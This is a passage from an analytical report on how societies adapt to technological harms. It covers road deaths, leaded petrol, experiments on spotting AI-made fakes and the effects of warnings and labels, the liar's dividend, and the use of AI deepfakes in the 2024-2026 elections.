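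Among children, caution did have a large effect. *Children's independent mobility* (Shaw, Watson and colleagues, 2013) followed up surveys of English schools from 1971 and 1990. In 1971, parents allowed 80% of seven- and eight-year-olds to go to school without an adult, but by 1990 the figure was 9%. Over the same period, traffic in Britain nearly doubled, while child road deaths nearly halved. Parents had taken children off roads that were still unsafe for them, mostly because they feared the traffic. Hillman and Adams, in *Children's Freedom and Safety*, therefore call accident statistics a misleading measure of children's safety.

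Like leaving calls unanswered, this defence required people to give something up, and it shifted some of the danger to others. Parents who drove their children to school added to the traffic facing those who still walked. Families without a car found it harder to keep their children away from the road. West German children in comparable areas had much more freedom than English children in 1990, although car ownership was higher there, so the English response wasn't the only one possible.

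According to the government's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), pedestrian deaths fell by 39% between 2004 and 2024, while the distance people walked rose by 21%. People staying off the roads therefore can't explain the later fall.

| Year | Pedestrian deaths | Billion miles walked | Deaths per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 671 | 12.5 | 54 |
| 2010 | 405 | 11.8 | 34 |
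| 2024 | 409 | 15.2 | 27 |

Almost all of the fall in the number of deaths came before 2010. After that, the number stayed about the same while people walked nearly 30% further, so walking a mile still became safer.

Police records show little sign that pedestrians have become more careful, though they may have. Officers cited a failure to look properly for 67% of the pedestrians in fatal or serious collisions with vehicles between 2020 and 2024, and cited the driver's or rider's failure to look for half of the vehicles. These are quick judgements, often made without much investigation. Even so, it seems that many people step out without looking and that more of them now survive.

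Speed is a large part of the reason. A pedestrian has about a 10% chance of dying when hit at 24 mph, 25% at 32 mph and 50% at 41 mph, according to research cited in *Investigating the impact of a 20 miles per hour speed limit intervention*. Our World in Data's *How Britain built some of the world's safest roads* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a 5% rise in average speed leads to 20% more deaths. *Evaluating the citywide Edinburgh 20mph speed limit intervention effects on traffic speed* found that average speeds fell by 1.34 mph, or 5.7%, a year after the city lowered its limits. If the rule also holds in reverse, that change would prevent about a fifth of deaths without pedestrians changing their behaviour. The Edinburgh study compared the same streets before and after the change but had no control city, so something else may have slowed the traffic a little.

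A limit also has to be enforced. Parliament abolished speed limits in 1930 because almost nobody obeyed them, and road deaths fell the next year, from 7,305 to 6,691. Four years later it set a 30 mph limit in built-up areas, and deaths fell again, from 7,343 in 1934 to 6,502 in 1935. Deaths fell by similar amounts after opposite decisions, which suggests that a single year's change is a poor guide to a law's effect.

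The campaign against drink-driving is more informative. Before 1967 the police had to prove that a driver was too drunk to control the car. A new law then set a blood alcohol limit, and the police got breathalysers. Deaths in drink-drive collisions fell from 1,640 in 1967 to about 300 a year now. The government also ran shocking advertisements throughout. Our World in Data judges that such campaigns have mixed, often unimpressive results on their own but can make a real difference alongside strong enforcement.

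The remaining measures are road design and vehicle rules, though nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to pedestrian safety. Motorways separate pedestrians from fast traffic, and roundabouts slow drivers down. Seat belts and airbags did a great deal for people inside cars but very little for anyone outside them. Vehicle standards change the technology itself, so they count as prevention under the definitions used so far. Britain's success came from a mixture of measures, most of which put the duty on drivers, councils and carmakers.

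### Leaded petrol

The American public distrusted leaded petrol before most people had used it. General Motors had discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. Newspapers called the product "loony gas" because the workers hallucinated before they died. Several cities and states banned it, and the makers suspended sales in 1925.

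The distrust lasted only until an official committee investigated. Its members examined a few hundred drivers and garage workers over some months, found no obvious poisoning, and reported in 1926 that they saw no good reason to prohibit the fuel. They added that longer experience might reveal slower harm and asked for more research. Over the next four decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research, and leaded petrol spread around the world.

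People had no way to see the slower harm. Exhaust fumes carried the lead into air, dust and soil, and children took it in without feeling ill. A child who lost a few IQ points looked like any other child, and no parent could trace the loss to a particular car or filling station. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had grown up with harmful levels of lead in their blood, and that the population had lost 824 million IQ points in total because of lead. The total depends on assumptions about how much a given dose lowers IQ, but even a fraction of it would be a very large loss for the public to have missed.

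Knowing about the lead wouldn't have helped much, because a family that gave up leaded petrol would still breathe the lead from other people's cars. Drivers also had little reason to give it up, since it cost a few cents less per gallon than unleaded. From 1975 most new American cars needed unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the devices that cleaned their exhaust. Surveys for the US Environmental Protection Agency in the early 1980s found that more than a tenth of the drivers of these cars still used leaded petrol.

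Governments ended the harm by removing lead from petrol. The US Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted amount in stages from the 1970s and set a very low limit in 1986. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Britain ended general sales at the start of 2000. Algeria was the last country to stop, in 2021. In 1994, James Pirkle and colleagues reported from national health surveys that average blood lead among Americans fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. They attributed the fall mainly to the change in petrol, and also to the end of lead solder in food cans.

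The bans on leaded petrol were prevention in the strict sense, because they stopped companies from selling the harmful product. Adaptation would have meant moving playgrounds away from main roads, testing children's blood and washing the dust off their hands. Some of these measures were worth taking, but they would have left the lead in the air.

### Six conditions for adaptation to work

Together with spam, doctored photographs and phishing, these cases suggest six conditions that make it easier for a society to adapt to a harm.

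1. The harm passes through a choice that the victim can refuse. Someone can decline to pay a fraudster, but a pedestrian can't decline to be hit.
2. People see failures quickly and can trace them to their cause. A crash leaves a wreck and a police report, while lead poisoning left nothing that a parent would notice.
3. Those who must change also bear the harm. Drivers had to slow down to protect people on foot, so somebody had to make them.
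4. Defences improve faster than the danger does. Spammers rewrite their messages and tobacco companies paid for doubt, whereas a car doesn't look for a way around a speed bump.
5. Distrust costs little. Refusing cigarettes costs a non-smoker nothing, but refusing phone calls may mean missing the doctor.
6. A single failure is survivable, so that somebody is left to learn from it.

The table applies the last condition to society as a whole, not to each victim, because adaptation depends on society being able to try again. The other entries summarise the evidence for each case before the main remedies took effect, except that the fourth column also covers the remedies.

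| Case | 1. Victim can refuse | 2. Failures show quickly | 3. Those who must change bear the harm | 4. Defences gain on the danger | 5. Distrust costs little | 6. Society survives a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Doctored photographs | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Phishing | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
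| Unwanted calls | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Smoking | Partly | No | Partly | Slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Road deaths | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Some of the entries are debatable. Spam gets "partly" in the first column because people can choose not to buy what it advertises but can't refuse to receive it. It gets "yes" in the third because mail companies had to deal with it and paid for doing so. Viewers can refuse to believe a doctored photograph, but the person in it can't stop others from believing it. Smokers can refuse a cigarette more easily before they are addicted.

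Public distrust protects people mainly when the first and fifth conditions hold, meaning that they can say no and lose little by doing so. None of the seven cases fully meets both conditions, which may be why distrust was never enough by itself. Smoking comes closest, and public knowledge achieved a good deal there, though slowly.

Institutions can sometimes make up for a missing condition. Road safety did not meet three of the six conditions, yet deaths still fell a long way. Police and courts gave drivers a reason to care about pedestrians, which dealt with the third condition, and lower speeds protected people who had made no choice. These measures were possible because deaths were easy to count, so officials could see where people were dying and whether a measure helped. Scientists measured the harm from leaded petrol very late. Until they did, drivers, oil companies and governments all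 lacked a reason to act, and by then two generations had breathed the lead.

A society that fails the second condition may therefore be worse off than one that fails the first or third, because it doesn't know that it has anything to adapt to. The seven cases are consistent with this, but they are too few to establish it.

### How far seven cases can be trusted

The table is a weak test of the six conditions because they come from the same seven cases that it scores, so they were bound to fit. Six conditions, each present or absent, allow 64 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. Someone could probably make a different explanation fit too, such as the wealth of the countries involved. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain, which had money, working courts and good records.

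Each case also had several causes. Cigarette taxes rose while advertising shrank and social attitudes changed. Lead was removed from petrol and food cans in the same years. Britain introduced roundabouts, breathalysers and better brakes within a few decades, and the figures can't show exactly how much each contributed.

The choice of cases matters even more. People who argue for adaptation naturally remember harms that caused alarm and then faded. Bernardi and colleagues chose smoking and pedestrian collisions as examples of harms that fell. A list that began with asbestos, antibiotic resistance and opioid painkillers would leave a gloomier impression. A fairer comparison would include every technology that caused serious alarm in a given period, whatever happened next, and have people score the conditions without knowing how each case turned out.

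The sixth column has a more serious form of the same problem. All seven entries are "yes", so these cases can't show what happens when the answer is "no". The condition rests on the theoretical argument that nobody learns from a disaster without survivors. No historical comparison could test the condition, because a society that failed it would have left nobody to record what happened.

The conclusion about each case also depends on when it is assessed. In 1966 British road deaths reached their peacetime peak of 7,985, about four in ten American adults smoked, and nearly all petrol contained lead. A researcher comparing these harms that year could reasonably have concluded that societies rarely adapt to a technology they enjoy using.

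## Experiments on distrust: spotting fakes and doubting the truth

Americans who stopped answering calls from strangers missed good calls along with bad ones. People who keep encountering AI-made pictures, voices and videos could similarly come to believe less of everything, or they could gain discernment, meaning they get better at telling which ones are fake. Exposing the public to harmless fakes makes sense as a policy only if people gain discernment and don't just grow suspicious. So far, experimenters have found it easier to produce suspicion than discernment.

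### Skill and suspicion

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill at spotting fakes from a tendency to call videos fake. Suppose every video gives a viewer some impression of fakeness. Fakes look faker than real videos on average, but the two groups overlap, so the viewer must pick a threshold and call everything above it fake. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures discernment. It is the gap between the average fake and the average real video in standard deviations, and a d′ of zero means the viewer is guessing. Response bias, written c, describes where the viewer puts the threshold. A c of zero means the viewer leans neither way, and a negative c means they lean towards answering "fake".

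**d′ = z(H) − z(F)**

**c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

H is the share of fake videos the viewer calls fake, and F is the share of real videos the viewer calls fake. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, measured both quantities with current video generators. They showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each of everyday scenes. Half of the clips were real, and the rest came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants judged 62.5% of all the clips correctly. The average d′ was 0.66 and the average c was 0.02, so they were slightly able to tell real clips from fake ones and had almost no bias toward either answer.

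Suppose a viewer with that skill and no bias toward calling videos real or fake watches 100 videos, 10 of which are fake. A warning about deepfakes lowers the viewer's threshold for calling a video fake by half a standard deviation (an invented figure) but doesn't improve their ability to spot fakes. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the viewer instead became about twice as skilled.

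| Viewer | Fakes caught (of 10) | Real videos rejected (of 90) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning (d′ = 0.66, c = 0) | 6.3 | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| After the warning (d′ = 0.66, c = −0.5) | 8.0 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| With more skill instead (d′ = 1.3, c = 0) | 7.4 | 23.2 | 25.8 |

The warning helps the viewer catch one or two more fakes, but also leads them to reject about 18 more real videos. That is worthwhile only if believing a fake does more than ten times as much harm as rejecting something real, which may be true of a video that asks for money but seems unlikely for ordinary news. The viewer's accusations also become slightly less informative. After the warning, more than 85% of the videos they call fake are real.

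Someone who believed all 100 videos would make only ten errors, fewer than anyone in the table, but would fall for every fraud. The number of errors is therefore a poor guide to how people should behave.

### How well people detect AI-made media now

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right 55.5% of the time across all media, where guessing gives 50%, and did best with voices, at 62%. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants, and found that people were right 56.1% of the time. They did better on real faces than on fake ones, though results varied a lot between studies.

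Averages like these combine good and bad fakes from several years. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested newer tools separately by showing 87 people 18 real clips and 18 AI-made ones. Viewers recognised as fake 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description. They judged 64% of the real clips to be real, but only 48% of the real nature scenes. The study used only six clips for each technique, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have changed these figures a lot.

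The rates reported by Sarfraz and colleagues imply that viewers answered "AI" for about 47% of the clips, when 50% were AI-generated. For the whole set, these rates don't support the general bias towards calling clips synthetic that the researchers describe, and viewers' suspicion was mostly about scenery.

Some people do much better with some material. *What you see is not what you get anymore*, a 2025 paper on AI-made images, describes a test in which 50,444 people recognised 76% of synthetic pictures and 74% of authentic photographs. How well people detect AI fakes therefore depends heavily on which generator made them and what they show.

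The best evidence of change over time comes from an online listening game. Players hear a clip, decide whether the voice is real, and then see the answer. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared 1,768 recent players with 472 from 2021.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake voices that players recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real voices that players accepted | 72.7% | 64.1% |

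Müller and Choong conclude that people have come to distrust real speech but haven't become worse at hearing flaws in synthetic speech. Their figures suggest that the fakes also became harder to hear. Players who kept their 2021 skill and only became more suspicious would have caught more fakes, about 80% of them, because a suspicious listener says "fake" more often about everything. With the formulas above, the pooled rates give a d′ that falls from 1.21 to 0.92 and a c that moves from about zero to −0.10.

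The comparison is loose, since the players chose to take part and the two games used different recordings. Noisier real clips could have lowered the second figure even if the public had not changed. The average for fakes also obscures the most worrying cases, which are voices from commercial services that anyone can buy. Players caught only 61% of these, compared with 75% of the voices from one older family of systems.

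Müller and Choong's detector did better than the players and was right 94.5% of the time, although such detectors often fail on systems they weren't trained on. In *Is this real?*, people outperformed an algorithm on deepfake videos but had more trouble with images.

### What practice and training add

In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) had 110 people judge 40 videos with sound, half of them fake, and showed them the right answer after each one, which is about as much help as a teacher could give. Participants then judged the same videos again in a new order. They did this with two collections of videos, and accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other.

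Participants improved by missing fewer fakes, without rejecting more real videos. But they still got about a third of the clips wrong, even though they had already seen the answer for every one. Some changed correct answers to incorrect ones. The gain may also come partly from remembering the answers, which wouldn't help with a new fake. Afterwards, participants rated their confidence about 12 points above their accuracy.

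Training people to look for particular flaws can work for a time. The 2025 paper on AI-made images describes an experiment in which accuracy on faces rose from 48% to 59% after people studied typical mistakes. Stockner and colleagues likewise found an average accuracy of 62.2% in experiments designed to improve detection, though these used different people and pictures from the rest. But *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites trials in which advice on detection strategies brought small gains at best, and *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of such interventions as mixed. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024), an article for PsyPost, covers a British experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked out the one fake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

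Practice seems to stop helping early. In the listening game, players averaged 67% over their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, and stopped improving after about 20. The real gain may be smaller, since players who did badly may have been the first to leave. Skill may also not carry over between media. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people could detect fake faces and fake voices better than chance, but that being good at one did not make someone good at the other.

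Training had small effects in these trials, as it did in the phishing trials. Spotting fakes is also harder to teach, because a lesson about badly drawn hands or stiff lips stops being useful when the next generator gets them right.

Knowing about AI may also make people too sure of themselves. As a group, the viewers in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their own scores almost perfectly, at 62%, but they overestimated their rank among other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who used AI more or rated their own AI literacy higher were more overconfident. Viewers who were too certain about individual clips were also more willing to share them. These are correlations, so they don't show that an AI course would make anyone careless.

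### Warnings and labels

If it is hard to teach people to spot fakes, a government might just remind them that fakes exist. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested three common measures on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage about misinformation, then judged true and false claims. All three measures lowered belief in the true claims as well as the false ones.

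A lower threshold would produce this result. Discernment may still have improved, because belief in the false claims could have fallen further than belief in the true ones. But if a campaign is judged only by how many falsehoods people reject, it will look successful even if it taught them nothing and only made them more doubtful.

*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, a 2025 study, reports that pupils who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of considering evidence against one's own view, gave lower reliability ratings to both true and false news.

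Labels on individual items could in principle do better, because they give people information about a specific item, but their effect depends on what that information is. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, each participant rated 16 headlines for accuracy or for willingness to share them. Half of the headlines were true, and ChatGPT had written half of them. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its ratings by 2.66 percentage points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and for human-written headlines that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. Labelling a false headline as false lowered its ratings by 9.33 points and had no significant effect on the true headlines nearby.

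The second experiment tested why the label lowered ratings. The label had no significant effect on participants who read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished the style. It lowered ratings among those who read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. Ratings fell by about the same amount among participants who got no explanation, who had apparently assumed that AI had done all the work.

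Neither kind of label changed how much participants trusted the news in general, but only the "false" label improved discernment. Somebody had to check the facts before applying that label, which makes it a form of institutional defence. Software or the publisher can apply an "AI-generated" label without knowing whether the story is true.

### When the guilty call the evidence fake

Suspicion also increases the liar's dividend. Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, the law professors who coined the term, expect false denials to become more persuasive as the public learns more about deepfakes, according to an essay from the Brennan Center.

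In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician and then read a response that the researchers had made up. In some versions the politician dismissed the story as fake. The researchers thought this could work by creating uncertainty about what had happened, or by rallying supporters against the opponents who had supposedly invented the story.

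Both approaches raised support for the politician among voters of different parties. They also worked better than apologising or staying silent, according to Williamson's summary for policymakers, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, so a politician who cared only about votes would have done best to lie.

However, the dividend appeared when participants read about the scandal in text but largely disappeared when they saw it on video. The false denials didn't lower participants' general trust in the media. In another of the experiments, a fact-check removed the politician's gain.

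The exception for video may not last. Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before Sora 2 and Veo 3 existed, when most people had good reason to think that a video of a politician was real. Viewers in Xue and colleagues' study rejected more than a third of real clips, and players of the 2026 listening game rejected 36% of real voices. A politician who dismisses a real recording as fake might therefore find many listeners already inclined to believe the denial. But half of the material in those tests was fake and everyone knew to look for it, while a news report gives people other reasons to believe a recording. Only a new experiment with today's public could settle whether denials still fail against video.

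### Knowing that a video is fake

People who say that awareness is enough assume that the public will recognise fakes and then disregard them. Even if a reliable label let people recognise a fake, they might not disregard it.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested the second step in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw an actor speak the lines, and others saw a deepfake with a different actor's face. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. Participants then said whether Carter was guilty and explained why.

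The second experiment also compared warnings. A general warning told people that deepfake videos exist, and a specific one said that the video they were about to watch had been flagged as a deepfake. The table shows the share of people who thought Carter guilty because of the video, which was 10.4% in the control group.

| Warning | Fake video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
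| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

Some people who saw the specific warning didn't believe it. But in the first experiment, of the 52 people who watched the fake after the specific warning and agreed it was fake, 54% still relied on it to find Carter guilty. In the other two experiments, the figures were 45% and 50%. The third used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating a burger, so the result doesn't depend on one video.

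The general warning lowered ratings of Carter's guilt for both the fake and the real video, but people were no more likely to say that the video was a deepfake, so it seems to have spread doubt without helping them identify fakes. In the table, ratings fell more for the fake than for the real video, which would be a gain in discernment, but the groups had only about 40 people each and the difference was not statistically reliable. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings. The specific warning was false when it came before the real video, and it still persuaded some people to discount a genuine confession, so a dishonest or careless label can itself create a liar's dividend.

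Carter doesn't exist, which raises a serious objection to these results. Some participants may have taken his confession in the fake video as part of a fictional plot, much as a filmgoer accepts that a character is a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but they acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

A larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), found similar results in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. In a deepfake podcast interview, a woman claimed to have seen a politician drive away from a crash. People who had been warned that the clip was probably fake still rated the politician as guiltier than people who had never seen the clip. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the woman had convictions for fraud.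 Even together, the warning and the information about her convictions only about halved the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues' explanation is that discarding the accusation leaves a gap in the story when there is no other suspect, and people dislike such gaps enough to keep using information they know is bad. If so, a correction should work better when it includes what really happened. That takes more work than adding a label, and somebody has to find out the truth first. The experimenters showed their warning on its own for at least five seconds, which gave it more attention than most labels on social media get.

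*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested home-made deepfakes of political scandals on 443 people. The fakes planted false memories and in some cases cut people's willingness to vote for the politician by up to 20%. But they weren't consistently more effective than plain text, so the harm may come from accusations in general, with video adding little. A follow-up with 300 people found that the fakes had no measurable lasting effect after participants received a full explanation. However, the researchers wrote that explanation to undo the harm, and participants had every reason to believe them, which is rarely true of a correction made during a political row. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports another experiment, in which fact-checks repaired only part of the damage.

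Awareness does help, since the specific warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment cut the share of people convinced by the fake from 87% to 47%. But a named person falsely accused in a fake video would still face many viewers who knew it was fake and thought worse of them anyway. For such accusations, the philosopher Matthew Crippen looks too optimistic in hoping that fakes will lose most of their force once people stop presuming that realistic images are true.

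### The argument that people already trust too little

Some researchers think the worry about gullible viewers is misplaced. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are wary by default of claims from unfamiliar sources, and are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information. Sacha Altay, who worked on the headline experiments, has developed the argument with Mercier and others.

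*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones, by 0.32 standard deviations, so their mistakes leaned towards disbelief.

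Readers can compare a news story's claim with what they already know, whereas a silent clip of a waterfall gives viewers almost nothing to check. This may explain why people did better on news than on video, where they barely beat chance. Fact-checkers also tend to pick out stories that sound odd. A plausible false story, or a faked call from a relative, may be harder to catch than these averages suggest.

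Alberto Acerbi, Altay and Mercier argue in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022) that even a perfect defence against misinformation can correct few errors, because misinformation is a small part of what most people read. Suppose someone sees 95 true stories and 5 false ones, and believes 60% of the true and 30% of the false. Stopping them from believing any false stories would correct an average of 1.5 errors, while raising belief in the true stories from 60% to 62% would correct 1.9. Emma Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement, carried by the science news service idw, that reliable news is still much more common than misinformation in many Western democracies, so measures that breed doubt could reduce trust in a lot of accurate news.

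If they are right, flooding people with harmless deepfakes would make the larger problem worse. Money would be better spent on newsrooms, or on ways to confirm where a genuine recording came from, because these give people reasons to believe.

The calculation wrongly treats all errors as equal, however. Disbelieving one more accurate report about a trade negotiation does a reader very little harm, while believing one cloned voice can cost a family its savings, so the argument is weaker for fraud than for news. The calculation also assumes an average person and today's mix of true and false content. Someone who spends hours a day in a channel full of fabrications sees a very different mix, and cheap generators could change the mix for everyone else.

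### What short experiments leave out

Nearly all of these experiments lasted a few minutes, and most told people to expect fakes. In many, half of the material was fake, which makes suspicion look less harmful than it is. With an even split, the warning in the worked example would raise the viewer's errors from 37 to 38 or 39 out of 100, and a researcher might well conclude that it did no harm. With 10 fakes in 100, the same warning raises them to 53.

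Experimenters also usually remove cues that people rely on in daily life. Xue and colleagues and Sarfraz and colleagues, for example, showed their clips without sound, so viewers had only the picture to judge by. This is a sensible way to measure how well people spot fakes by sight. But in Jeffrey Westling's account of the years after Photoshop, which is the most hopeful one, readers stopped judging the picture and began to judge who had published it. People making the same change now would show no improvement in a test that hides the source, and they might do worse if they had stopped paying attention to visual flaws.

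People also get less feedback outside the laboratory. Players of the listening game found out within a second whether they were right. Someone who believes a fake video of a politician may never learn that it was fake, and someone who rejects a real one is even less likely to discover the mistake. People could therefore learn less from years of exposure than from an afternoon of practice with feedback, and could end up more confident.

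Harm might also build up too slowly to notice. Altay and Gilardi found no loss of trust in the news after 16 headlines, and Schiff and colleagues found none after a single false denial. Both results are weak evidence about a person who sees such labels and denials every day for five years. It is equally possible that the suspicion Hoes and colleagues produced fades within a week, or that people get used to warnings and ignore them.

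The listening game covers five years, but it compares different players hearing different voices. A better study would follow the same people for several years and assign some of them at random to regular training or warnings. Its tests would use new fakes each time, include real material in realistic proportions, and show sources as people normally see them. The researchers would also have to record which true material participants refused to believe, since counting only the fakes they caught would miss most of the harm.

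## The record so far: election fakes, sexual images and harm to chatbot users

Experiments on distrust usually last minutes, but the public has lived with AI fakes and chatbots for several years. Three of the resulting harms are common enough to study outside the lab, and belief plays a different role in each. A fake video of a candidate does harm mostly when voters believe it. A fake sexual picture hurts the person in it even when every viewer knows it is fake. A chatbot can harm people who choose to trust it and may not welcome a warning.

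### Election fakes in 2024

In January 2024, at the start of a year of elections in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk in the world and said AI was amplifying it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, and they later checked this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They reviewed every case in the magazine WIRED's database of known AI use in that year's elections and judged whether the maker meant to deceive. For the deceptive cases, they also estimated the cost of making something similar without AI.

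Half of the 78 cases showed no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his voice to read out messages he typed, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. The makers of the other 39 wanted people to believe something false. Four of those fakes were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception worldwide.

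Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor could have made an equivalent of each deceptive fake for a few hundred dollars at most. Many people made deceptive fakes without AI. Someone cut the word "not" from a genuine recording of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made content.

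The cost argument works better for one fake than for many. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a New Orleans magician needed 20 minutes and $1 to make the audio for a recorded call in which Joe Biden's cloned voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A campaign that wants one recording will hardly care whether it costs $1 or $300. But if it wants 1,000 recordings, each for a different town, the total is $1,000 or $300,000. Kapoor and Narayanan had already answered this point in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that the expensive part is getting a falsehood in front of people, and that AI doesn't make that any cheaper.

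Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many gaps, though a German Marshall Fund list that started in September 2023 has only 133 entries. Both lists contain only fakes that somebody noticed, so neither would include a fake that fooled everybody.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. Meta removed it, and she won with about 63% of the vote. Her win doesn't rule out that the fake kept some of her supporters at home, and in a close race even a small number would have mattered.

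The US midterms of November 2026 were a much larger test. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 political ads that sponsors had made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September, it had found 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Its October count was 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

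Sponsors paid these sums to show the ads, not to make them. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that distribution is the expensive part, but a campaign with money can buy it.

The totals overstate deception in one way, because they include ads that used AI only to improve the pictures. Other ads put opponents in invented scenes. Xinhua describes one in which the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughs at a card reading "Death to America". In the September count, 69% of the ads carried no notice of AI use. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the share of videos without a notice at over 70% in October.

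Foreign governments have also found ways past editors, who did much to keep doctored photographs out of newspapers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. The operatives tried to place almost 100 of the stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of the material before OpenAI stopped the operation.

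Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an audit in which answers about when, where and how to vote were mostly 92 to 95% accurate, and less accurate in Spanish. Only 8% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of those roughly 21 million people had asked one such voting question, one to two million would have got a wrong answer.

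### Why the effects of election fakes have looked small

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that in every country that voted in 2024, AI misinformation had much less impact than people had feared. At least three explanations are possible, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What to expect as fakes get better and more common |
|---|---|
| Voters are wary | Effects stay small while voters stay wary, but voters may also doubt real footage |
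| Political persuasion is weak in general | Effects stay small even if voters believe the fakes |
| Few people have seriously tried | Effects could grow quickly |

Some evidence suggests that voters are wary. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study in which researchers for a foundation of political consultants put AI notices on real and fake videos. The notices made voters significantly more distrustful of what they saw. But most AI ads in the midterms had no notice, and people in laboratory tests can barely tell a good fake from a real clip. Voters who resist fakes are therefore probably discounting political ads in general, or messages from the other side. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry voters will start to doubt what is real.

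There is better evidence that attempts to persuade voters have little effect. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments, and their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on people's choice of candidate in American general elections. Kapoor and Narayanan add that people seek out falsehoods that suit views they already hold, so extra fakes would compete for the attention of the same committed partisans. They think this applies best to polarised countries with close races, where both sides already reach most voters.

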